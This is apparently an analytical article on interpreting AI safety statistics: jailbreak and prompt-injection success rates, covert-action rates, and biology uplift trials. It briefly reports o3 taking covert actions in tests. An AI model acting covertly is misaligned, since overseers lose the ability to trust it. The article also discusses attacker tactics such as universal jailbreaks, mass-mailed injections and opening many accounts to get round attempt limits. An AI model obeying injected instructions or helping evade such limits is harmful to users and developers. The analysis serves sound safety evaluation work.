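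OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can have a big effect on its figures because the conversations are so rare. It estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.03% signs of heightened emotional attachment. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

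Suppose 100 of every million messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag about 1,090 messages, of which only 8% are real cases. If engineers then halve the false-positive rate, the detector will flag about 590 messages, and the estimated prevalence will fall by nearly half without any change in users.

This is a reasonable argument for reporting a relative reduction. If most flagged conversations are ordinary ones that both versions of the model handle well, the measured rate of undesired replies will be far too low for both versions, but the ratio will be about right. The ratio is reliable only if the detector and the mix of conversations stay the same over the period. The argument also doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't publish a rough starting rate with a warning, as it did for prevalence.

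### Safe responses "improved by 50%"

In May 2026 OpenAI announced changes to help ChatGPT notice danger that emerges gradually, within a long conversation or across several. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe-response performance in long conversations "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests across several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

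The announcement gives no starting rate, final rate or number of test conversations for any of the four results. Every pair in this table is consistent with a 50% improvement, depending on what the 50% refers to.

| Meaning of "improved by 50%" | Safe before | Safe after | Additional safe responses per 1,000 | Reduction in unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many safe responses again | 20% | 30% | 100 | 12.5% |
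| Half as many safe responses again | 60% | 90% | 300 | 75% |
| 50 percentage points more | 10% | 60% | 500 | 56% |
| 50 percentage points more | 45% | 95% | 500 | 91% |
| Half as many unsafe responses | 80% | 90% | 100 | 50% |
| Half as many unsafe responses | 98% | 99% | 10 | 50% |

The first meaning is the most natural, because OpenAI explains that the tests measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. If that meaning is right, the safe-response rate started at 67% at most, since a higher start would have put the final rate above 100%. The earlier system would then have failed in at least a third of the test conversations about suicide and self-harm. By the same reasoning, the starting rate was at most 86% for the 16% improvement, 72% for the 39% improvement, and 66% for the 52% improvement.

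The real starting rates could be far below these limits, so we can't tell which improvement was the largest in percentage points. For example, a 50% increase from 20% adds 10 percentage points, while a 16% increase from 80% adds almost 13. OpenAI designed the tests to be challenging, so publishing a low starting rate wouldn't have implied that ChatGPT usually fails people in danger.

The same announcement does give absolute scores for the short notes ChatGPT now uses about earlier conversations that raised safety concerns. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy.

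### Jailbreaks: from 86% to 4.4%

A jailbreak is an input designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defense in which separate models, called classifiers, screen Claude's inputs and outputs and block harmful content. Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the classifiers, 86% of them succeeded, and with the classifiers 4.4% did. The success rate fell by a factor of 19.5, which is 81.6 percentage points, or 94.9% in relative terms. If each prompt ran once, about 440 still succeeded with the classifiers, enough to make the ratio fairly precise, with a 95% interval of about 18 to 21.

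Anthropic adds that the guarded model refused over 95% of the attempts. This figure is 100% minus the 4.4% that succeeded, so it includes the 14% of prompts that Claude blocked without the classifiers. It is close to the relative reduction only because the baseline was so high. If just 10% of the prompts had worked at first, a fall to 4.4% would still mean that the model refused over 95% of attempts, but the classifiers would have removed only 56% of the successes.

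A fixed set of prompts can't adapt to a defense, so Anthropic also invited people to attack the system. In a week-long public demonstration, participants tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on all the questions. Four is 1.2% of the 339 people who passed at least one question, but only 0.03% of the 13,960 who tried the demonstration, so the choice of denominator changes the success rate by a factor of about 41. Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 to focus on people with some skill at jailbreaking.

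*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes the successor to this system, which judges each reply in the context of the conversation and sends only suspicious exchanges to the classifiers that use more compute. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack produced answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give. Under this strict definition of success, an attack that worked on seven of the questions wouldn't count.

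Anthropic reports one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per 1,000 queries. With only one event, the 95% interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.03 per 1,000. It would be wrong to compare this rate with the earlier 4.4% and claim an 8,700-fold improvement, because the 4.4% is the share of prompts that succeeded and the newer rate is the number of weaknesses testers discovered per 1,000 queries. An attacker could exploit the same weakness many times.

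The successor also refuses fewer harmless requests. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 0.05% in one month of real traffic, which it calls an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline for that percentage is 0.38%, the increase in refusals that Anthropic measured for the original system in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase was a net 19 refusals, and the company said in 2025 that it wasn't statistically significant. The true increase could therefore have been close to zero, leaving hardly anything to reduce. If the estimate is right, though, the improvement is worth having, because a difference of 0.33 percentage points means 3.3 million fewer needless refusals per billion requests.

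### Prompt injection: from 0.6% to 0.1%

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 1, 2026) reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan. It has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan selected from public competitions because they tended to work on more than one model. The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once.

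| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The success rate for a single attack attempt fell sixfold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, a drop of half a percentage point. Anthropic also gives the counts behind Fable 5.1's result, which include runs where a safety classifier blocked a request and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Attacks succeeded in 4 of the 5,471 runs that Fable 5.1 handled itself and 1 of the 1,653 that Opus 4.8 took over. The combined rate is 5 of 7,124, or 0.07%, with a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.16% if the runs were independent. Even if Fable 5's rate were exactly 0.6%, that interval would be consistent with an improvement of anywhere from about 4-fold to 26-fold.

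Fable 5.1's attack success rate is now itself a near-zero baseline. If attacks on a later model succeeded in 10 of 7,124 runs, someone could report that the model was twice as vulnerable as Fable 5.1, although chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

Success rates also varied widely by type of task, which the average doesn't show. After 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 0.3% in coding, and 0.0% in other tool use.

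The size of an improvement also depends on which version of the benchmark is used. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. The September card reports 4.8% for the same model. Anthropic had since added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and had started to run the test with its blocking classifiers switched on. Fable 5.1's rate of 1.0% is a 4.8-fold improvement over the newer Opus 5 figure, which comes from the same version of the test, but only a twofold improvement over the older one.

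The Decoder also reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true rate on such scenarios could still be as high as 2.3%.

The benchmark doesn't measure how well Fable 5.1 would resist attacks written specifically for it. Anthropic reports results only for models that the competitions didn't target, because attackers tailor their methods to the targeted models, which then tend to do worse. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but it leaves out the tailored attacks that a determined attacker would use.

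Fable 5.1 is no longer Anthropic's latest model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, describes that model in its summary as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed in November.

### What the remaining rate means at scale

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the number of opportunities. If o3 faced a million situations like those in the covert-action tests, it would take 130,000 covert actions at a rate of 13% and 4,000 at a rate of 0.4%. That is a very large improvement, but it still leaves a very large number of covert actions. Because the tests were designed to make covert action useful, the 0.4% rate should be multiplied by the number of situations of that kind, not by all uses of the model.

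OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 500,000 of every billion messages show signs of suicidal thoughts. A 65% reduction in the rate of undesired replies to those 500,000 messages could mean 130,000 fewer such replies, if the rate fell from 40% to 14%, or 6,500 fewer, if it fell from 2% to 0.7%.

A low rate per attempt can also become a high chance of at least one failure. By the earlier formula for independent attempts, a rate of 0.4% over 250 attempts gives

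1 − 0.996²⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.367 = 63%.

At a success rate of 0.004, the expected number of successes in 250 attempts is one. Whenever the rate is small and the expected number is one, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The next table treats o3's two rates as if they were an attacker's success rates.

| Independent attempts | At least one success at 13% | At least one success at 0.4% | Ratio |
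|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.4% | 32.5 |
| 10 | 75% | 3.9% | 19 |
| 50 | 99.9% | 18% | 5.5 |
| 250 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 98% | 1.02 |

The expected number of successes still differs by a factor of 32.5 in every row. After 250 attempts, for example, it is 32.5 at the higher rate and 1 at the lower. This number matters most if each success does separate damage. If an attacker needs only one success, such as one stolen password, the chance of at least one matters more, and the thirtyfold difference in that chance has mostly disappeared by the 250th attempt.

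Published results suggest that real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks on that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula gives 38% after ten attempts, which is close, and 99% after 100, which is far too high. One simple explanation is that each attempt has about a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the rest. This would give 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published figures, although other explanations could fit too.

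VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% after 200. If attempts were independent, the rate would reach that level after about eight. The formula therefore tends to exaggerate the danger when some cases are much harder to break than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

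It can also understate the danger, because attackers learn and can share what works. In Anthropic's public demonstration, the chance of clearing all eight levels evidently changed between the first day and the last. Once someone has found a universal jailbreak, later attempts with it may succeed close to 100% of the time until the developer fixes the weakness. The number of attempts matters too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and broke every model at least once. Even a 0.07% success rate would produce about 190 successes in that many attempts.

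### When a relative cut equals the harm avoided

Relative figures can still be informative. Expected harm is the number of opportunities times the failure rate times the average harm per failure. If only the failure rate changes, cutting it by 65% cuts expected harm by 65%, whether the rate started at 40% or 2%. In that case, a company that reports only the percentage correctly reports the share of expected harm avoided, but not how much remains.

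This reasoning applies to most of OpenAI's sensitive conversations, because people in distress generally aren't trying to provoke a bad reply, and a safe reply to one person doesn't cause an undesired reply to another. An exception is long conversations in which a user keeps asking for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI tests these separately and estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them.

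Growth in usage can offset a lower rate, however. After a 65% reduction in the rate, the number of undesired replies returns to its old level once usage has grown 2.9-fold. After a thirtyfold reduction, usage would have to grow thirtyfold, or less if people respond to the lower rate by giving the model riskier work.

A safeguard can also change the average harm per failure. If 900 of 1,000 failures each do one unit of harm and the other 100 each do 50, the total is 5,900 units. A safeguard that prevents 890 of the minor failures and 10 of the serious ones reduces failures by 90% but harm by only 24%. For jailbreaks, average harm per failure may instead fall, because some of the methods that get past a safeguard also make the model less capable. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks lowered a model's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. If a safeguard leaves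 attackers with only such methods, harm falls by a larger percentage than the success rate does.

A lower success rate per attempt prevents less harm when attackers persist. At a success rate of 13%, an attacker who makes independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding within five. At 0.4%, it takes 173 attempts to reach the same chance. The safeguard makes the attack about 35 times as much work, but it prevents the harm only if the attacker gives up or someone intervenes. If every attacker can keep trying until an attempt works, they all still succeed despite the 97% reduction in the success rate per attempt.

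A developer can restore much of the benefit by limiting the number of attempts. Anthropic points out that in real use, unlike in its demonstration, it could watch for people who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and update its defenses. If it stopped each attacker after 10 attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be 3.9% at a success rate of 0.4% per attempt, compared with 75% at a rate of 13%. That is still a 19-fold reduction, but an attacker who opened 25 accounts would again have 250 attempts.

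Prompt injection makes such limits harder to enforce because the attacker can spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes. If each agent that reads the email has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect one success on average, and has a 63% chance of at least one, without contacting anyone twice. If the agents all run the same model, they may respond almost identically, so the email could fail everywhere or compromise most of them at once.

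## What do "times more" figures say about AI help with biological weapons?

A large ratio is good news in a developer's report on a safeguard, but a warning in a test of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without it. Anthropic has published a figure of 2.53 for Claude Opus 4, and the UK AI Security Institute has published one of nearly five. Yet the largest laboratory trial so far found a ratio slightly below one. These figures measure different things. The 4.16 compares the odds of a correct answer, the 2.53 compares marks for a written plan, and the laboratory trial's ratio compares how many people finished the work.

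### How an uplift study works

Researchers usually recruit novices, because the main worry is that AI could supply expertise attackers lack. The control group works with the internet alone, and the treatment group also has AI. In some studies, each person instead alternates between the two conditions, so that differences in ability cancel out. The real task would be dangerous, so participants do a substitute for part of it, such as answering exam questions, writing a plan or doing laboratory work with harmless materials.

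Graders then assess the results, ideally without knowing who had AI. If each attempt either succeeds or fails, the researchers can divide one group's success rate by the other's to get a risk ratio. If graders award points instead, dividing one group's average score by the other's also produces a "times more" figure, but it isn't a ratio of probabilities.

Keeping AI out of the control group takes some effort. Zhang and colleagues had their control participants use a search page without AI summaries. In the laboratory trial, the researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, but 4 of the 76 control participants still reported using AI occasionally.

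Few developers run such studies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

### "4.16 times more accurate"

Zhang and colleagues studied two groups. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks, each working either with AI or without it throughout. The tasks came from eight benchmarks and took up to 13 hours. Participants with AI could use several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

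The paper's abstract gives the headline figure of 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. In the body of the paper, Zhang and colleagues call this range an "odds-ratio confidence interval" and report that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Dividing 17% by 5% gives 3.4, and applying an odds ratio of 4.16 to a baseline of 5% gives 18%, or 3.6 times the baseline. The risk ratio is therefore about 3.5, not 4.16, and the absolute gain is about 12 percentage points.

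The ends of the interval need the same conversion. This table assumes that the baseline is exactly 5%.

| | Odds ratio | Accuracy with AI | Risk ratio | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end | 2.63 | 12% | 2.4 | 7 points |
| Estimate | 4.16 | 18% | 3.6 | 13 points |
| Upper end | 6.87 | 27% | 5.3 | 22 points |

A reader who mistakes 4.16 for the risk ratio overestimates that ratio by about a fifth. The error is small because both rates are fairly low, and it doesn't affect the conclusion that AI helped a lot. But the abstract gives neither rate, so someone who reads only the abstract can't notice the error or learn that novices with AI still got most answers wrong.

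The 5% and 17% are adjusted figures from a statistical model, probably for a typical participant and question. The raw scores vary much more. The next table shows four of the tasks.

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 points |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 points |
| ABC-Bench, Fragment | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 points |
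| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.92 | −4.8 points |

The Virology Capabilities Test has the highest ratio of the three but the smallest gain. Its baseline is also based on very few correct answers. The study used 60 of the test's questions and lists two participants per question. The 5.1% baseline is about three correct answers if that means one person in each condition, or about six if it means two. If the counts were 3 of 60 and 17 of 60, the 95% interval for the ratio would be about 1.8 to 18. Even that interval is too narrow, because the same ten people answered all the questions.

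The baseline for the Fragment task may reflect a single person's success. Fifteen people attempted the task, and if each either passed or failed, the scores match one success among six people without AI and seven among nine with it. On another ABC-Bench task, both groups scored zero, so the ratio is undefined.

Long-Form Virology is the only benchmark on which AI didn't help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because they gave all participants, including the control group, the key published paper, so people had to read the literature rather than search for it. With a baseline of 58%, the ratio also couldn't have exceeded 1.7. Their explanation is plausible, but it is based on one task with about 15 participants. The task's instructions also left out a required section, so the researchers had to grade answers to the last part on seven criteria instead of ten.

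Changing the comparison group also changes the ratio. Experts with internet access scored 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test, so novices with AI did 1.25 times as well as experts, compared with 5.4 times as well as novices without AI. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, below both the experts' 32.5% and the 49.2% that AI scored alone. An uplift study therefore partly measures people's skill in using AI, and the ratio could rise as they get better at it, without any change to the models.

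### Four people against five

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could do laboratory work, rather than answer questions about it. Their organization, Active Site, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) that together model the core of a process for making a virus. The materials were harmless, and the tasks weren't linked into one continuous process.

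Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The absolute difference is −1.4 percentage points, with an interval of −9.9 to 6.9.

The trial was too small to show that AI makes people worse at laboratory work, or to rule out that it doubles their completion rate. If one more person had finished with AI and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.2. If the true completion rates were 4% without AI and 8% with it, a trial of this size would still find fewer completions with AI about one time in ten. By the earlier formula for test size, reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

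Hong and colleagues had expected much higher rates. When planning the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of people would finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. In both predictions, AI slightly more than doubles the rate, which is inside the interval for the ratio. But the predicted gains, 21.6 and 15 percentage points, are both outside the interval for the difference. The trial therefore provides little information about the ratio, but it shows that AI didn't enable a large share of novices to finish.

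Baselines varied widely across the individual tasks. The baselines in this table are calculated from the published ratios and differences, and the brackets contain 95% intervals.

| Task | Rate without AI | Risk ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
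| Virus production | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

RNA quantification has the highest ratio, but the difference is three or four additional successes per 100 people. The difference for cell culture is almost 14 per 100, though its ratio is only 1.25. Cell culture also has the best evidence of a real effect, since participants with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average.

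After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which moves noisy estimates for individual tasks toward the overall pattern. For a new task of the same general kind, the model estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. (The upper limit matches the one for the main outcome by coincidence.) For completing all three core tasks, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

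The pooled estimate makes a modest benefit more likely than none. It also makes a tripling unlikely if the tasks resemble one another, as the model assumes. But the researchers chose this analysis because the main outcome had so few successes, and the analysis can't replace the test they had planned. The 1.42 also shouldn't be multiplied across tasks. For three tasks, that would give a ratio of 2.9 for completing all of them, more than twice the model's estimate.

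Intermediate steps provide more events to count. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people with AI than without it got that far. For each task, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%. This pattern is more consistent than the final results, but it is weaker than 21 out of 22 sounds. The comparisons overlap heavily, since anyone who reaches a late step has also reached the earlier ones. Some steps were also very early, such as starting a task or requesting materials. AI helped people request materials sooner, but in molecular cloning, people with AI requested the correct ones at about the same rate as people without it.

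An earlier laboratory pilot by Anthropic had the opposite problem, a high baseline. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that eight people tried some basic procedures in 2024 and that Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, which left little room for AI to improve the results.

### A ratio of marks

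Anthropic reported its figure of 2.53 in the system card for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans using a detailed marking scheme.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control |
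|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

A score of 63% means that a plan earned 63% of the available marks, not that it had a 63% chance of working. Every participant in the trial made at least one critical failure, so the number of plans without one was zero in both groups, and the ratio for that outcome is undefined. With so few people, zero is also weak evidence of safety, because even ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%.

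The ratio of two scores depends on where the marking scheme puts zero. For the same reason, a day at 20°C isn't twice as hot as one at 10°C. In Fahrenheit, those temperatures are 68 and 50. Suppose Deloitte's scheme has 100 marks, 15 of them for things everybody gets right. Removing those marks, or adding more like them, would change the ratio even if nobody's plan changed.

| Marking scheme | Without AI | With Opus 4 | Ratio | Difference |
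|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 25 marks | 63 marks | 2.5 | 38 marks |
| Without 15 marks that everyone earns | 10 marks | 48 marks | 4.8 | 38 marks |
| With 25 more marks that everyone earns | 50 marks | 88 marks | 1.8 | 38 marks |

Anthropic hasn't published the scheme, so outsiders can't judge which version is the most sensible. Ratios from the same scheme are still comparable. When Deloitte updated its scheme, for example, Anthropic recalculated the result for the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and got 1.53. But the 2.53 for Opus 4 isn't comparable with the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues, and it doesn't mean that Opus 4 makes an attack 2.53 times as likely to succeed.

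OpenAI avoided the problem in a 2024 trial of GPT-4 by reporting differences in score. Access to the model raised accuracy on a ten-point scale by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. A difference doesn't depend on where zero lies, although it does depend on how the scoring scheme weights each part of the answer.

Anthropic had also decided in advance that an uplift ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable, and that one of 5 or more, "or raw uplift ≥ 0.8", would create significant additional risk. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times a control score of 25% is 125%. If scores can't exceed 100%, the largest possible ratio was 4, so no model could have reached 5, however dangerous it was.

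The "raw uplift" limit doesn't help. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, the group with AI would have to score 105% to reach the limit when the control group scores 25%. Ho and Berg suggest that it may instead be the difference divided by the score with AI. In that case it equals one minus the inverse of the ratio, so a ratio of 5 gives 0.8 and the two limits are equivalent. A limit stated as a ratio becomes harder to reach as the control group does better, and a ratio of 5 is impossible when the control group scores above 20%.

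### How the ratio entered the safeguard decision

Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable. The company nevertheless released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stronger protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic requires these for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain or use such weapons. In the system card, it called the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Anthropic kept the ordinary safeguards for Sonnet 4, which had a ratio of 1.70.

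This decision follows the rule in Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections*, which applies the stronger safeguards when a model reaches the threshold or when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is far enough below it. A result just under the limit doesn't show that a model is far enough below the threshold, especially a result from groups of eight to ten people.

The system card doesn't define its "±" figures. If they are standard deviations, the reading that makes the averages most precise, and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio is about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. Sonnet 4's interval is about 1.2 to 2.5, which doesn't. These rough intervals support treating the two models differently, but if the "±" figures are themselves 95% intervals, Sonnet 4's ratio could be as high as 3.

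Anthropic also had evidence other than the ratio. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks it did without human help, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as a sign of ASL-3 capability. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains the decision without mentioning the 2.53 ratio. It cites Opus 4's better performance than Sonnet 3.7 on related tasks and outside testers' reports that the model behaved differently from any they had tested before. Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the stronger safeguards and described them as a precaution.

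Ho and Berg concluded that the tests AI companies had published by June 2025 were not strong evidence that AI enables amateurs to make biological weapons. The tests largely leave out hands-on skill and access to a suitable lab, which skeptics consider the main obstacles. But they also thought Anthropic was largely justified, because the same evidence couldn't rule the danger out. That seems right. The score ratio was too crude to show how dangerous the model was, but a company that has promised to assume danger until it can show otherwise doesn't need that measurement.

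### The figures for 2026 models

Anthropic's more recent trials use specialists rather than novices as the baseline. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, which examines the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, the company already treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical backgrounds make known weapons, and its assessments now focus on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers.

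In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, biologists with doctoral-level training scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with only the internet. The figure for Opus 4 was higher, at 2.53, but this doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 is less capable, because the participants and task were different and experts presumably earn more marks without help.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes two uplift trials, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios. In the virology trial, graders counted critical failures as well as giving marks. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the card, gives an average of 11.6 failures per plan for people with only the internet and 4.3 for people with the new model. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the card, also gives 4.3 for the new model, with 5.6 for Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6.

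| Comparison for Mythos Preview | Critical failures | Ratio | Relative reduction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With internet only | 11.6 to 4.3 | 0.37 | 63% | 7.3 fewer |
| With Opus 4.6 | 6.6 to 4.3 | 0.65 | 35% | 2.3 fewer |
| With Opus 4.5 | 5.6 to 4.3 | 0.77 | 23% | 1.3 fewer |

A count of failures has a true zero, so unlike ratios of marks, these ratios don't depend on an arbitrary starting point. But a plan with four critical failures would still fail. Nobody in the trial produced a complete protocol, according to *RSP Evaluations*, and in the trial on catastrophic scenarios the graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

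The ratio of failures can also be very different from the change in the chance of success. Suppose failures were scattered among plans at random. With an average of 11.6 failures per plan, about one plan in 110,000 would have none. With an average of 4.3, about one in 74 would. A 2.7-fold fall in failures would then mean a roughly 1,500-fold rise in the chance of a flawless plan. But if everyone fails at one particular step, that chance is zero in both groups. The averages are consistent with either case.

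The relative improvement is smaller when the same kind of work is measured in marks. In Anthropic's 2026 trials, people with AI earned an average of 64% of the available marks, 1.7 times the internet-only group's average of 37%.

Such results have made Anthropic less certain. It judged that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, doesn't cross its higher threshold, for help with novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes biology as a "zone of ambiguity" where quick tests can no longer show that risk is low but don't show that it is high. Laboratory trials haven't resolved this, partly because they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Most of the models in the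 Active Site trial were already available when it began in June 2025, and the results appeared almost eight months later.

### When a small chance matters

A tiny chance can stay tiny even after a large relative increase. If an amateur's chance of carrying out a biological attack is one in 100 million, multiplying it by 2.5 makes it one in 40 million. Skeptics of the danger can therefore accept every published ratio and still think AI makes little difference.

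Those who worry more can reply that a successful attack could do enormous harm. Anthropic places the subject "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios" and says its staff disagree about the size of the risk. If the damage is large enough, raising the chance of success by even a thousandth of a percentage point can add a lot of expected harm. The next table uses invented numbers for 1,000 attempts and a risk ratio of 2.5.

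| Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Deaths per successful attack | Additional expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 40 million | 1,000,000 | 15 |

The ratio is the same in every row, but the additional deaths differ by a factor of up to 100,000. Whether a ratio of 2.5 is alarming therefore depends almost entirely on the real baseline and the severity of an attack, which uplift trials don't measure. The baselines of 5% and 6.6% in the two 2026 studies come from exam questions and supervised laboratory tasks, so they can't serve as estimates of how often real attackers would succeed.

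The best reason to report a ratio here is that an attack requires several steps, and the chance of completing all of them is the product of the chances for each. Suppose AI raises the chance of a workable plan from 2% to 5%, and one person in 100 with such a plan could carry it out. The overall chance then rises from 0.02% to 0.05%. The ratio is still 2.5, but the absolute difference is 0.03 percentage points instead of 3. If a trial tests only one step, its risk ratio may therefore apply to the whole attack, but its absolute difference can't.

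That works only if AI doesn't change who reaches the later steps. People who can plan an attack only with AI may be less skilled than those who can plan one alone, and so more likely to fail in the laboratory. Then the ratio for the whole attack would be smaller than the ratio for planning. The Active Site results are compatible with this, since people with AI got further through the steps but didn't finish more often, though nine completions are too few to establish it. The ratio could also be larger if AI helps at several steps, and the number of attempts might grow if AI persuades more people they could succeed.

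## What does it mean when an AI agent goes from almost no successes to many?

In the biology trials, people did the work themselves and used AI for advice. Developers and governments also test agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, and agents' success rates in computer security have risen much faster. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had written two working attacks on part of the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts. In April, it reported 181 working attacks by a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.

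### From 2 exploits to 181

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox over two weeks. The researchers then gave the model the flaws it had reported and asked it to write exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. The attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two exploits.

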